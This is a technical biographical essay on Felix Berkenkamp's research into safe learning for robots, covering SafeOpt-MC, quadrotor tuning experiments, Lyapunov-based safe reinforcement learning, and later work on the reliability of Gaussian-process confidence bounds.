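# Felix Berkenkamp: career and research on safe learning, from ETH Zurich and Toronto to the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence

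## Education, doctorate and the safety problem he chose

Felix Berkenkamp is a machine learning researcher who studies how robots can learn by trial and error without crashing. He trained as a mechanical engineer at ETH Zurich and completed his doctorate there in 2019. Other researchers cite him mainly for learning algorithms with a mathematical safety guarantee that holds from the first trial onward, whereas most methods have guarantees only about the end result. After his doctorate, he moved to the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. His profile in Bosch's *Our People* describes a similar interest in using uncertainty to make better decisions while a system is still learning.

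### Toronto, before the doctorate

Berkenkamp was a master's exchange student in 2014 at the Dynamic Systems Lab, which the roboticist Angela Schoellig ran at the University of Toronto's aerospace institute. His project there was on "robustness guarantees for learning systems", according to the alumni list on the lab's *Team* page. He received his master's degree in mechanical engineering from ETH in 2015, according to the short biography in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018). The lab's alumni list also includes him in 2019 as a doctoral student whom Schoellig advised jointly with Andreas Krause of ETH, although his doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), mentions only short visits to Toronto.

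The exchange project started from an old split between two groups of engineers. Since the 1980s, control engineers have dealt with an inaccurate model of a machine by stating in advance how wrong it might be, then designing one controller that keeps the machine stable for every possibility in that range. This approach, called robust control, limits performance because the range never narrows and the controller has to stay cautious. Learning methods do narrow the range, and by 2014 some of them performed very well once they had learned, but they didn't guarantee that the robot would stay stable while it was learning. *Learning-based Robust Control*, a paper Berkenkamp and Schoellig wrote for a robotics workshop that September, combined the two approaches for what they described as the first time, though only in simulation.

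By July 2015 they had a real drone. Berkenkamp and Schoellig, in *Safe and Robust Learning Control with Gaussian Processes*, split the machine's motion into a part f that an engineer can write down and a part g that nobody knows:

next state = f(state, action) + g(state, action)

They learned g from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. Close to one operating point, such as hovering, they approximated the motion with linear equations and used the Gaussian process to get a 95 percent range for each coefficient. An optimization routine then looked for a single controller that stabilizes every combination of coefficients in those ranges. More data narrows the ranges, so the controller can be less conservative.

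They tested the method on a commercial quadrotor, the AR.Drone 2.0, without a prior model of how it moves, so f predicted only that the drone would stay where it was. Then they moved its target position by one meter in two directions at once. The controller computed from 800 measurements was slow to settle, while the one computed from 3,000 measurements, or 37.5 seconds of flight, followed the target closely.

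A person flew the drone by hand to collect the data, so the experiment is evidence that a controller can improve and stay stable, but it leaves open how a machine could collect its own data safely. The guarantee also holds only near the operating point. The Gaussian process needs settings too, and Berkenkamp and Schoellig suggested getting them from bounds that an engineer already has, data from an expert pilot, or data from a phase in which "the controller is allowed to fail". A robot that must never fail can't use the last option, and Berkenkamp's doctorate starts roughly from this problem.

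### The doctorate in Zurich

Berkenkamp wrote the thesis in Krause's Learning & Adaptive Systems group in ETH's computer science department, with Schoellig as second adviser. Krause was the examiner, and Schoellig and Manfred Morari, a control theorist at the University of Pennsylvania, were the co-examiners.

The thesis draws largely on six papers and technical reports from 2016 to 2019, which do not include the two Toronto papers. Part of it covers tuning a controller's settings directly, without a model of the machine, and includes the SafeOpt-MC algorithm and its trials on a flying robot. The rest covers learning a model of the machine and checking stability on that model with Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities whose steady decrease shows that a system settles down.

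Berkenkamp did most of this work with others. He credits Matteo Turchetta, a colleague in Krause's group, with involvement in large parts of it, and Torsten Koller and Joschka Boedecker with contributing to the chapters on predicting a robot's path several steps ahead. Koller, Riccardo Moriconi and Spencer Richards were among eight ETH master's students whom he thanks for going on to publish beyond their projects. Moriconi and Richards also co-authored work on stability with him. Outside ETH he worked with Alonso Marco, Manuel Wüthrich, Shromona Ghosh and Rikky Duivenvoorden, a master's student in Schoellig's lab. He also thanks Jan Poland for a "long and ongoing collaboration" with the engineering company ABB, which made several of the projects possible.

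### The 2018 fellowship

In May 2018 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy chose Berkenkamp and six others from more than 180 applicants as its first AI fellows. The seven received about $1,245,000 in total over five years. They included Noam Brown, who had built a program that beat top players at no-limit poker. Open Philanthropy selected for academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning. It also wanted people who were keen to focus their research on AI's large-scale, long-term effects on the world.

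The funder thought that AI might eventually change civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, most likely for the better but with significant risks. The same announcement described Berkenkamp's aims in more practical terms. He wanted robots to learn safely and on their own in uncertain real-world surroundings, which he thought required new algorithms that respect the machine's physical limits and come with theoretical guarantees.

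Berkenkamp appears to have made no public statement on the risks of advanced AI or on AI governance. The fellowship shows that Open Philanthropy saw in him the interest it was looking for. But he argues for safe learning only in terms of robots, so his work gives little reason to think he shares the funder's opinions.

### An unknown world, or a wrong goal

That case begins with an autonomous flying robot. At each moment the robot has a state (its position, speed and tilt) and applies an action, such as a command to its motors. The next state depends on both, and on random disturbances such as gusts of wind. Each step earns a numerical reward, and the policy is the rule that picks an action in every state. If engineers knew the physics exactly, they could calculate the policy with the highest total reward. In reinforcement learning they don't know it exactly, so the robot has to learn by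 trial which actions earn the most reward.

Learning by trial and error can damage a robot. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2018) put this on the title slide of their Lund talk, *Safe model-based learning for robot control*: "Breaking your robot is only fun in simulation". Safe exploration means gathering the data that learning needs without breaking a safety constraint. For the flying robot, the constraint might be to hit no obstacle. It starts by hovering, which is safe. It can then use the data it collects to move on to slow flight, always slow enough to stop when an obstacle appears, and it flies fast only once it has learned how it responds.

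Berkenkamp distinguishes two main sources of unsafe behavior in reinforcement learning, citing a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. In the first, people can define safety precisely but do not know the environment, so they cannot predict which motor commands will cause a crash. In the second, the goal is missing or wrong. For example, a flying robot rewarded for fast deliveries might speed through a crowd at head height without touching anyone. Perfect knowledge of the physics would not prevent this, and often nobody knows how to measure safety.

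Between a wrong goal and an unknown environment, Berkenkamp chose to study the unknown environment, "since it is more tractable to analyze". That is a reasonable way to choose a thesis topic, and he doesn't claim that a wrong goal matters less. But the choice limits his results, because he assumes the reward is a known, fixed function, while reinforcement learning in general often has to discover it. Every guarantee in the thesis therefore concerns a constraint that a person wrote down, and the proof still holds if that person forgot to account for a crowd.

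Berkenkamp designs his algorithms to satisfy safety constraints despite random gusts, with high probability over the whole learning process. He rejects safety on average as a standard because a system can meet it and still break its constraints frequently. For example, a robot that usually clears a wall by a wide margin could still hit it every tenth flight.

### The alternatives he turns down

Most reinforcement learning algorithms explore at random, which ensures that the learner eventually tries every action and so can find the best one. In a simulator, a crash does no damage, and Berkenkamp acknowledges that learning has succeeded there, on Atari games and on Go. But he objects that a robot that tries every action will eventually take one that breaks it.

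A human supervisor could step in before that happens. People can notice dangers that engineers didn't think to specify, and Berkenkamp's own 2015 drone data came from a human pilot. Alternatively, the robot could have a backup maneuver that rescues it from any state, so the learning algorithm could explore without restriction. Berkenkamp objects that both approaches often "solve the problem by assumption". They switch between learning and safety, but the difficult knowledge of when to intervene and how to recover has to come from outside the system.

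Berkenkamp's own methods also assume something of the sort. With no prior knowledge, the first command could cause a crash, so all his methods need a safe starting point, such as a policy that can hover, and his model-based algorithms also keep a backup. But he assumes less, because the starting policy may perform terribly and need only be safe in a small region. The algorithm then works out from data where else it can go and still get back. This seems a fair distinction for a drone, since a controller that can hover is easy to come by and one that can recover from every possible tumble is not. For a machine with no safe way of doing nothing, a safe starting point would be a much bigger assumption.

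Starting small also makes learning harder. To find out whether a fast route is safe, the robot may first have to practice getting back to its hovering region, on routes that it will never use again and that earn little reward. An ordinary learner can skip this practice. Berkenkamp therefore warns that a standard exploration method does not keep its performance guarantees when a safety check is added.

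### Measuring what the robot has yet to learn

Instead of relying on random trials, Berkenkamp proposes measuring what the robot doesn't know. Two kinds of uncertainty affect the flying robot. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more data can't remove, such as gusts that differ from flight to flight. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, for instance about how the robot responds at speeds it has never flown. More flying reduces epistemic uncertainty, so this is the kind a learner can use to decide where to explore and where to keep out for now.

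Berkenkamp's usual tool for epistemic uncertainty is the Gaussian process. Take the unknown force that acts on the robot at each speed. Before any data, the model allows a wide band of values everywhere. Each measurement pulls the prediction toward the measured value and narrows the band nearby. How far "nearby" reaches depends on the kernel, the part of the model that says how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A common choice makes the correlation between two speeds a distance d apart equal to

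exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the relation fades. Say ℓ is 1 meter per second and the robot measures the force precisely while hovering. At 0.2 meters per second the remaining uncertainty is about a fifth of what it was. At 1 meter per second it is still about 80 percent, and at 3 the measurement has taught the model practically nothing. So the robot's progress from hovering to slow flight to fast flight follows from the mathematics, provided the kernel is right. If the true force changes more abruptly than the kernel allows, the band will be too narrow in just the places where the robot is about to go.

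A safety guarantee needs that band to be a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated high probability. Berkenkamp's requirement is strict. With μₙ(a) for the prediction at input a after n rounds of data and σₙ(a) for its standard deviation, he asks that

|f(a) − μₙ(a)| ≤ βₙ σₙ(a)

hold for all inputs and all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The "at once" matters a great deal. A 95 percent interval that held only separately for each decision would miss one time in twenty, and a robot that makes 80 decisions a second would face four misses a second on average.

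The multiplier βₙ has to be large enough to prevent this. From earlier work by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, and by Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan, Berkenkamp takes the value

βₙ = B + 4s √(I + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here s is the noise level of the measurements, I is the amount of information they have provided so far, and B is an upper limit on how complicated the true function is, as measured by the kernel. The intervals hold for any function within this limit, even one chosen by an adversary. But someone has to supply B beforehand, and the guarantee no longer applies if the true function exceeds it.

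Bayesian optimization uses the same model to choose what to try next. Suppose two settings determine how sharply the robot corrects an error in its position, and the only way to score a pair of settings is to fly with it. To keep the number of flights small, the method fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next pair. A well-known rule, GP-UCB, picks the pair with the highest upper end of its confidence interval. If one pair is predicted to score 5, give or take 1, and another 4, give or take 3, the rule picks the second because it might reach 7. Niranjan Srinivas, Krause and colleagues proved that, under conditions on the kernel, this rule leads to scores close to the best possible.

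The second pair might also score as low as 1, which on a real robot could mean a crash. GP-UCB has no way to rule out such a flight, but SafeOpt does, and Berkenkamp extended it to handle several safety constraints at once.

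## Tuning a robot's controller without unsafe trials

In 2015, Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimization in which a trial counts as safe if its performance score stays above a minimum. For a flying robot, each trial is a short flight with one value for each number an engineer wants to tune. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to run the algorithm on a real robot, which they reported in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

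A performance score can be a poor measure of safety, though. The shortest route past an obstacle may also pass closest to it. In *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) therefore presented SafeOpt-MC, a version that learns any number of safety constraint functions in addition to the performance function f. A setting is safe only if every constraint function is at least 0 there. One constraint might be the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight, and another how far its rotation stays below a limit.

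### One round, step by step

Each round starts by fitting Gaussian processes to the results of all flights so far. For every function i and setting a, they give a prediction μᵢ(a) and a standard deviation σᵢ(a), which the algorithm turns into a lower and an upper bound:

lᵢ(a) = μᵢ(a) − β σᵢ(a)

uᵢ(a) = μᵢ(a) + β σᵢ(a)

Next it forms the safe set. In the version that Berkenkamp flew, this contains the starting settings S₀ and every setting whose lower bounds all pass:

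S = S₀ ∪ {a : lᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for every constraint i}

The original SafeOpt has a stricter test for new settings, which uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast a function can change between settings. It adds a new setting a′ to the safe set only if, for each constraint, some setting a already in the set has lᵢ(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0. Berkenkamp dropped L from the practical version because it is one more number to guess, and the kernel already contains assumptions about smoothness.

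Within the safe set, only two kinds of setting are worth a flight. The possible maximizers could still turn out to be the best:

M = {a in S : u_f(a) ≥ the highest l_f in S}

If one safe setting is sure to score at least 3, for example, another whose upper bound is 2.5 is no longer a candidate for the best. Expanders are safe settings that could enlarge the safe set if tested. To check a setting a, the algorithm assumes that a flight with it gave the best plausible result, uᵢ(a), and recomputes the bounds. If any setting outside the safe set would then count as safe, a is an expander.

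The robot flies with the setting that has the widest interval uᵢ(a) − lᵢ(a), for any function i, among all the maximizers and expanders. The algorithm adds the result to the model and begins the next round. When the engineer stops, it recommends the safe setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

In a constructed example with one constraint and β = 2, setting A has a mean of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.2. Its lower bound is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the robot may fly with it. The neighboring setting B has the same mean but a deviation of 0.3, which gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the robot may not fly with it yet.

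If the model gives the values at A and B a correlation of 0.6, an exact measurement at A cuts B's standard deviation to 0.3 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.24 and moves B's mean by 0.9 times the difference between the measured and predicted values at A. If A comes out at 0.5, as predicted, B's lower bound rises to 0.02 and B joins the safe set. If A comes out at 0.4, B's mean falls to 0.41, its lower bound is −0.07, and B stays out of the set. Before the flight, A counts as an expander because its highest plausible value, 0.9, would raise B's lower bound to 0.38.

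### Carrying knowledge to a new task

A drone's best setting may depend on things the algorithm doesn't choose, such as the battery level or the speed that a user asks for. Berkenkamp and his co-authors call these contexts. They multiply the kernel over settings by a second kernel over contexts:

k((a, z), (a′, z′)) = k_settings(a, a′) × k_contexts(z, z′)

The result of one flight then helps predict the result of another if the two have similar settings and similar contexts. The algorithm can use data from flights at one speed to certify settings as safe at a slightly higher speed that the robot has never flown.

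The safety proof carries over as long as the algorithm already has at least one known safe setting for every context that comes up. If it has none, it has to stop and request expert input. A sudden large change of context can therefore halt the learning.

### The guarantee

The theorem for SafeOpt-MC assumes a finite list of settings. The functions must stay within the complexity limit B and change no faster than a known rate L. The measurement noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at most about as common as under a normal distribution. The starting set must contain at least one setting, and every setting in it must be safe. β must be calculated using the formula with B, the noise and the information gained.

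Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every flight in the whole run satisfies every constraint. With the same probability, the recommended setting eventually comes within ε of the best one that the algorithm can safely reach. With q constraints, this takes at most the smallest number of flights n for which

n / (βₙ² γ) ≥ c (|R| + 1) / ε²

where γ is the most information that n(q + 1) measurements could provide, |R| is the number of reachable settings and c depends on the noise. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large.

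The algorithm can safely reach a setting only through a chain of steps from the starting set, each short enough to be certified safe using L. Its guarantee doesn't cover better settings beyond an unsafe gap, so it can meet the guarantee and still miss the best safe controller.

Without L, Berkenkamp and colleagues still prove safety, but they no longer prove that the algorithm explores everything within reach. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps the exploration proof by replacing L with a limit that follows from the kernel and the function's complexity, which makes it even more important to know that complexity.

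### The quadrotor flights

The experiments again used an AR.Drone 2.0, tracked by overhead cameras. In the first, the drone had to move one meter sideways within five seconds. Two numbers determined how hard it tilted in response to its position error and its speed. The algorithm started from a stable but sluggish pair and could choose from 10,000 pairs, some of which were certain to cause a crash. Safety meant only that a pair should not perform much worse than the starting one.

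In 30 flights, no setting performed below the threshold. The tuned drone reached its target quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths but don't give a percentage. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with an unstable pair, because the model's uncertainty was highest there.

The second experiment shows why safety needed functions separate from performance. The drone had the same task but a more sophisticated controller, with a time constant (how quickly it reacts) and a damping ratio (how strongly it resists overshooting). The team measured performance by the average position error. With safety still defined by performance alone, the algorithm moved toward ever faster reactions, which amplified measurement noise. The drone had a serious crash, and the team stopped the run.

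Technically, the crash doesn't contradict the theorem. Performance improved steadily as the drone's reactions got faster and then collapsed, and such a sudden drop violates the theorem's smoothness assumption. But nobody had ruled out a sudden drop beforehand, and a user of the method would be in the same position. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a constraint that the drone rotate no faster than 0.5 radians per second, which gives an earlier warning of trouble. With this constraint, the algorithm stopped short of the dangerous region and improved performance by increasing the damping instead.

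They then tuned the controller to fly a circle with a radius of one meter at one meter per second. The constraints were the same rotation limit and an average error of at most 0.2 meters. At first the drone lagged behind its moving target and cut the circle short. Tuning brought it much closer to the circle without violating either constraint.

The algorithm then treated speed as the context. It reused the data from the slower circle and always chose the highest speed for which it already knew a safe setting. It reached 1.8 meters per second without a violation, and beyond that the drone could no longer stay close enough to the circle. The best reaction time also changed with speed, and the aggressive settings that worked at 1 meter per second became unsafe at 1.8.

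Berkenkamp released the code as SafeOpt, a free Python library that he no longer actively maintains. It also includes the original algorithm and a version for larger numbers of parameters. According to its documentation, the library defaults to β = 2 and no Lipschitz constant, so safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process and the fixed multiplier β.

### Do the bounds hold in practice?

The proof calculates β from a formula, but the flights and the library set it to 2. Berkenkamp and his co-authors write that the formula can be too cautious for experiments, and that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each round rather than over the whole run. This is a weaker standard than the one in Berkenkamp's thesis. Even if the model is right, thirty flights would have about an even chance of at least one violation if every setting's lower bound were exactly 0 and the errors were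 independent. Most real flights have more margin than that.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested how often the confidence intervals fail under a shortcut used in every implementation they knew of. The examples they list set β to 2, 3 or 4. They generated 100 artificial functions, each with an RKHS norm (a measure of complexity) of exactly 10, and drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With β = 2, the confidence interval missed part of the function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, though the rate varied greatly between functions.

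They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. They compared β = 2 with Real-β-SafeOpt, their repair, which computes a valid multiplier from the data:

β = B + (s/√λ) √(2 ln(det(Id + K/λ)/δ))

Here, s is the noise level, λ is the noise variance in the model, K holds the kernel values between all settings tried so far, and Id is the identity matrix. The table also includes LoSBO, their other repair. Final performance is the recommended setting's margin above the safety threshold, as a share of the largest possible margin.

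| Version | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

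The average failure rate of 4 percent and the 29 percent for the worst function are both too high for a machine that must not fail. These rates don't apply directly to Berkenkamp's library, because Fiedler and colleagues tested the original algorithm with a correct Lipschitz constant. By default, the library omits the check that uses this constant, so it relies even more on the interval.

The valid multiplier works only if B is known. Berkenkamp advises choosing a cautious model and accepting slower learning, but in these tests, two-thirds of the runs couldn't start when B was set to twice its true value. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no way to turn an engineer's knowledge of a real machine into a number for B, so it is hard to say what a cautious choice would be. This seems to me the most serious objection to the method, because no one can use a proof with an unknown constant to determine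 whether the next flight is safe.

Berkenkamp had already worked on a related problem, optimizing without knowing the right kernel settings, in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019), written with Schoellig and Krause. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the algorithm gradually shortens the length scale and raises B until the model is rich enough to include the true function. But the algorithm has no safety constraints, and nobody can tell when the model has become rich enough. This is fine for an optimizer that can tolerate some bad early trials, but a drone might crash before the model is rich enough.

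LoSBO avoids B altogether. It decides what is safe from a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a measurement y at setting a, it admits every setting a′ with

y − E − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

If a constraint measures 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 and the constraint changes by at most 2 per unit, then every setting within 0.2 units of the tested one is certain to be safe, rather than safe with high probability. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose where to look, so a bad β can lead to wasted flights but not to a crash. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it doesn't in some contrived cases.

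LoSBO brings back the Lipschitz constant, L, which Berkenkamp had removed as too hard to specify. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers can get it from physics or a detailed simulation. A limit on a slope is easier to discuss with an engineer than an RKHS norm. But LoSBO's record of no unsafe trials comes from tests in which Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10 percent, which nobody can do for a real drone. A sudden drop in performance like the one in the second quadrotor experiment would require a very large L, and then the safe set would hardly grow. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) has since extended LoSBO to several constraints, using ideas from SafeOpt-MC.

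Tokmak and colleagues estimate B from the data instead. In every round, they generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and set B near the top of the range of their complexities. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. They also tuned two numbers in the controller of a real inverted pendulum in 30 rounds without an unsafe trial. However, the method assumes that the true function's complexity comes from the same distribution as the complexities of the random functions. As they acknowledge, this amounts to a prior belief about the machine, so some of the guesswork remains.

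Some assumption of this kind may be unavoidable. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out that, in general, a finite number of samples only gives an underestimate of the RKHS norm. It proposes extrapolating from how the error shrinks as samples accumulate, for functions that can be measured safely and without noise, conditions that a drone in flight doesn't meet.

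### Safe regions beyond a gap

Even with perfect bounds, SafeOpt can only spread outward from its starting set. Suppose both gentle and very stiff settings of a robot arm are safe, but those in between make it shake. A search that starts among the gentle settings will never reach the stiff ones, however good they are. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, describes the same limit and how a poor starting set can trap the search.

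Krause, Turchetta and others from Berkenkamp's old group worked on a way to get from one region of safe settings to another. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) alternates between two stages. The local stage works like SafeOpt, but it also records every state the robot passes through on a safe run and the setting in use. If the robot returns to one of those states, the recorded setting will keep it safe, so each record also serves as a backup plan.

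In the global stage the robot tries a setting that nobody has certified, and the algorithm watches its state x throughout. The trial may continue as long as some record, with setting aₛ and state xₛ, satisfies

lᵢ(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ (‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ) for every constraint i

where Lₓ limits how fast the constraints change with the state and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. Once no record passes, the robot switches to the best backup. If the trial ends without a switch, the new setting is safe and the local stage can explore around it. Berkenkamp's thesis criticizes methods that assume a rescue maneuver from the outset. GoSafeOpt learns its rescues from its own safe runs, which largely answers that criticism.

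Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm. In a simulation with two parameters and a second safe region cut off from the first, SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting point in 200 trials. GoSafeOpt reached the second region and came within 0.007 of the best value from an exhaustive search. On average, 99.9 percent of its trials were safe, compared with 100 percent for SafeOpt. On the real arm, which was next to a wall, they tuned three stiffness values in three runs of 50 trials. Neither GoSafeOpt nor a version of SafeOpt for larger problems had an unsafe trial, and GoSafeOpt found a controller that followed the path better than the manufacturer's. It isn't certain that the real arm had separate safe regions, so the simulation is better evidence that GoSafeOpt can move between them.

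GoSafeOpt requires more knowledge and equipment than SafeOpt. SafeOpt needs only a result at the end of each trial, whereas GoSafeOpt needs frequent measurements of the robot's state, a value for Ξ and Lipschitz constants for the constraints. Its predecessor, *GoSafe* (2021), also had to explore the robot's possible states systematically, which is impractical beyond about three state dimensions. GoSafeOpt avoids this systematic exploration but still needs B, so Fiedler's objection applies to it as well.

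It also handles fewer kinds of constraint, because safety has to depend on the worst moment of a run, such as when the robot is closest to a wall. The rotation limit from the quadrotor flights would qualify, but the limit on average error would not, because a rescue can't undo error that has already built up.

An easier way to cross the gap between safe regions is to relax the safety standard. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) uses the upper bound instead of the lower one to judge safety, which lets the search reach separate regions without any backup. By the paper's own formula, though, any bound above the mean guarantees safety at each step with a probability of less than one half. This could suit a problem in which many settings are safe anyway and a failure does little harm.

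## Learning a model of the system while keeping it stable

SafeOpt evaluates each flight as a whole and does not learn how the robot moves from one moment to the next. An algorithm that models the motion can use every measurement and work out which states are safe to enter. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) provided a safety guarantee for such an algorithm. The paper addressed two limitations of the 2015 drone experiment in Toronto, where the guarantee held only close to hovering and a person had to fly the drone to collect the data.

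### Proving that the system can get back

As in Toronto, the model of the motion is the sum of a known part, here h(x, a), and an unknown part, g(x, a), which a Gaussian process learns. Here x is the state and a is the action. The policy π should bring the system to a resting point, such as a pendulum standing upright. Its region of attraction is a set of starting states from which the system reaches that point without leaving the set. Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as staying in this region. Nobody knows the region in advance, and it changes with the policy, so a policy that performs better near the resting point might recover from fewer states.

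A Lyapunov function v is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good choice. The states with v(x) ≤ c form a level set. If every step from a state in this set lowers v, the system can't leave, because v would have to rise above c, and it eventually settles at the resting point. Checking single steps is therefore enough to establish long-term stability.

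With a learned model, the next state is uncertain. The Gaussian process predicts μ(x, a) with an error of at most βσ(x, a), and if v changes by at most L_v per unit, the highest plausible value of v after the step is

u(x, a) = v(μ(x, a)) + L_v β σ(x, a)

The policy passes the check at x if u(x, π(x)) < v(x).

In a constructed example, the state is a single number x, and v is its distance from zero. Under the current policy, the next state is 0.8x plus an error of at most 0.05 + 0.15x². The distance is certain to shrink if 0.8|x| + 0.05 + 0.15x² < |x|, which simplifies to 3x² − 4|x| + 1 < 0. This holds for |x| between 1/3 and 1. A state at 0.9 ends up at most 0.8915 from zero, but a state at 2 might move out to 2.25. If new data halve the error bound, the condition becomes 3x² − 8|x| + 1 < 0, and the range grows to about 0.13 to 2.54, although the policy hasn't changed.

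A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Each grid point has to pass with a margin that covers the states around it:

u(x, π(x)) < v(x) − Lτ, with L = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for the motion and the policy. Moving a distance τ from a grid point changes the action by at most L_π τ, and so the next state by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ. Multiplying by L_v bounds the change in v after the step, and the final L_v bounds the change in v(x).

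The margin can shrink the certified range or eliminate it. Suppose that in the example the next state changes by at most 1.2 per unit of x, so L = 2.2. With grid points 0.01 apart, τ is 0.005 and the margin is 0.011, which cuts the original range of 1/3 to 1 down to about 0.47 to 0.86. With points 0.02 apart, the margin is 0.022. This exceeds the largest decrease that the model can guarantee anywhere, about 0.017, so the check can't certify any part of the range.

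The algorithm then finds the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes, and uses that level set as its estimate of the region of attraction. Points very close to the resting point always fail, because v is almost zero there and cannot fall by the full margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that the initial policy already stabilizes the system in a small region around the resting point, and the algorithm counts that region as safe from the start.

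### Improving the policy and choosing the data

Ideally, the algorithm would pick the policy with the largest certified region. This is intractable in general, so the practical version adjusts a neural network by gradient descent to minimize the following sum over the grid states:

cost now + discount × predicted later cost + λ(u(x, π(x)) − v(x) + Lτ)

The last term penalizes policies that fail the check or come close to failing it. The guarantee comes only from the next step, in which the algorithm computes the largest certified level set for the new policy. If that region has shrunk, the robot can go back to the old policy.

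To learn more, the robot also has to try actions that its policy wouldn't choose. Such an action may raise v as long as the system ends up inside the certified region, where the policy can take over again, so the algorithm requires u(x, a) ≤ c. Among the state-action pairs that meet this condition, it picks the one with the widest interval between the lower and upper bounds on v after the step, takes a measurement there and updates the model.

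The main theorem assumes that the motion is deterministic and that the motion, the policy and v all change at limited rates. It also requires a suitable v, the safe starting policy, sub-Gaussian measurement noise, a known limit B on the complexity of g, and a β computed with the same kind of formula as in SafeOpt-MC. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, the certified region always lies inside the true region, and no chosen measurement takes the system out of the true region.

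The theorem also guarantees thorough exploration. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm certifies at least as much as an ideal learner that, after each step, knows v to within ε wherever it can safely measure. The limit on the number of measurements has the same form as for SafeOpt-MC, except that |R| now counts the state-action pairs on the grid that safe learning could ever reach. The exploration guarantee holds only for the idealized algorithm, which can reach any state in the region at will. The practical version keeps only the safety guarantee.

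Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to keep it from falling beyond a certain angle. They deliberately gave the model h too low a mass and no friction, so the starting policy pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown, the policy performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. They plot the region but don't give its size.

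They set β to 2, as in the quadrotor flights. The check then holds with high probability for each state separately but not for all states at once, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment. Because the pendulum was simulated, they could compare the certified region with the true one, and the certified region lay inside it. That is good evidence for this pendulum, but the comparison isn't possible on a robot whose true region is unknown.

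### Planning several steps ahead

The idealized algorithm has to return to the safe region in one step, which keeps exploration close to that region. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) allows several steps. In model predictive control, the controller plans a sequence of actions, applies only the first and then plans again. The controller in this paper accepts a plan only if it ends in a known safe set, where a backup controller can take over.

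The difficulty is that errors build up along the plan. Koller and colleagues enclose all plausible states at each step in an ellipsoid. To get the next ellipsoid, they move and stretch the current one according to a linear approximation of the motion, then enlarge it by an allowance for error in each direction:

βσ + L_g r + (L_h/2) r²

The first term is the model's uncertainty at the center of the ellipsoid. The other terms cover how much g could change between the center and the farthest edge, a distance r away, at a rate of at most L_g. They also cover how far h could bend away from a straight line over that distance, where L_h limits how quickly its slope can change. The ellipsoids would soon become too large to be useful if the plan did not account for what the robot will observe on the way, so each planned action includes a correction that pulls the state back toward the center.

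A plan is acceptable if every ellipsoid satisfies the state constraints, every action is within the motor's limits, and the last ellipsoid fits inside the safe set. After the first action, the controller looks for a new plan. If it can't find one, because new data shifted the predictions or the optimization failed, it follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The robot starts in the safe set, so it always has either a certified plan or the backup controller, and the guarantee holds with high probability for as long as it operates.

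Safety and performance need different planning horizons. A racing driver can plan an emergency stop over a short distance, but has to look past the next corner to choose a good speed. Koller and colleagues therefore plan a short path back to safety together with a longer path for the task, and both must begin with the same action.

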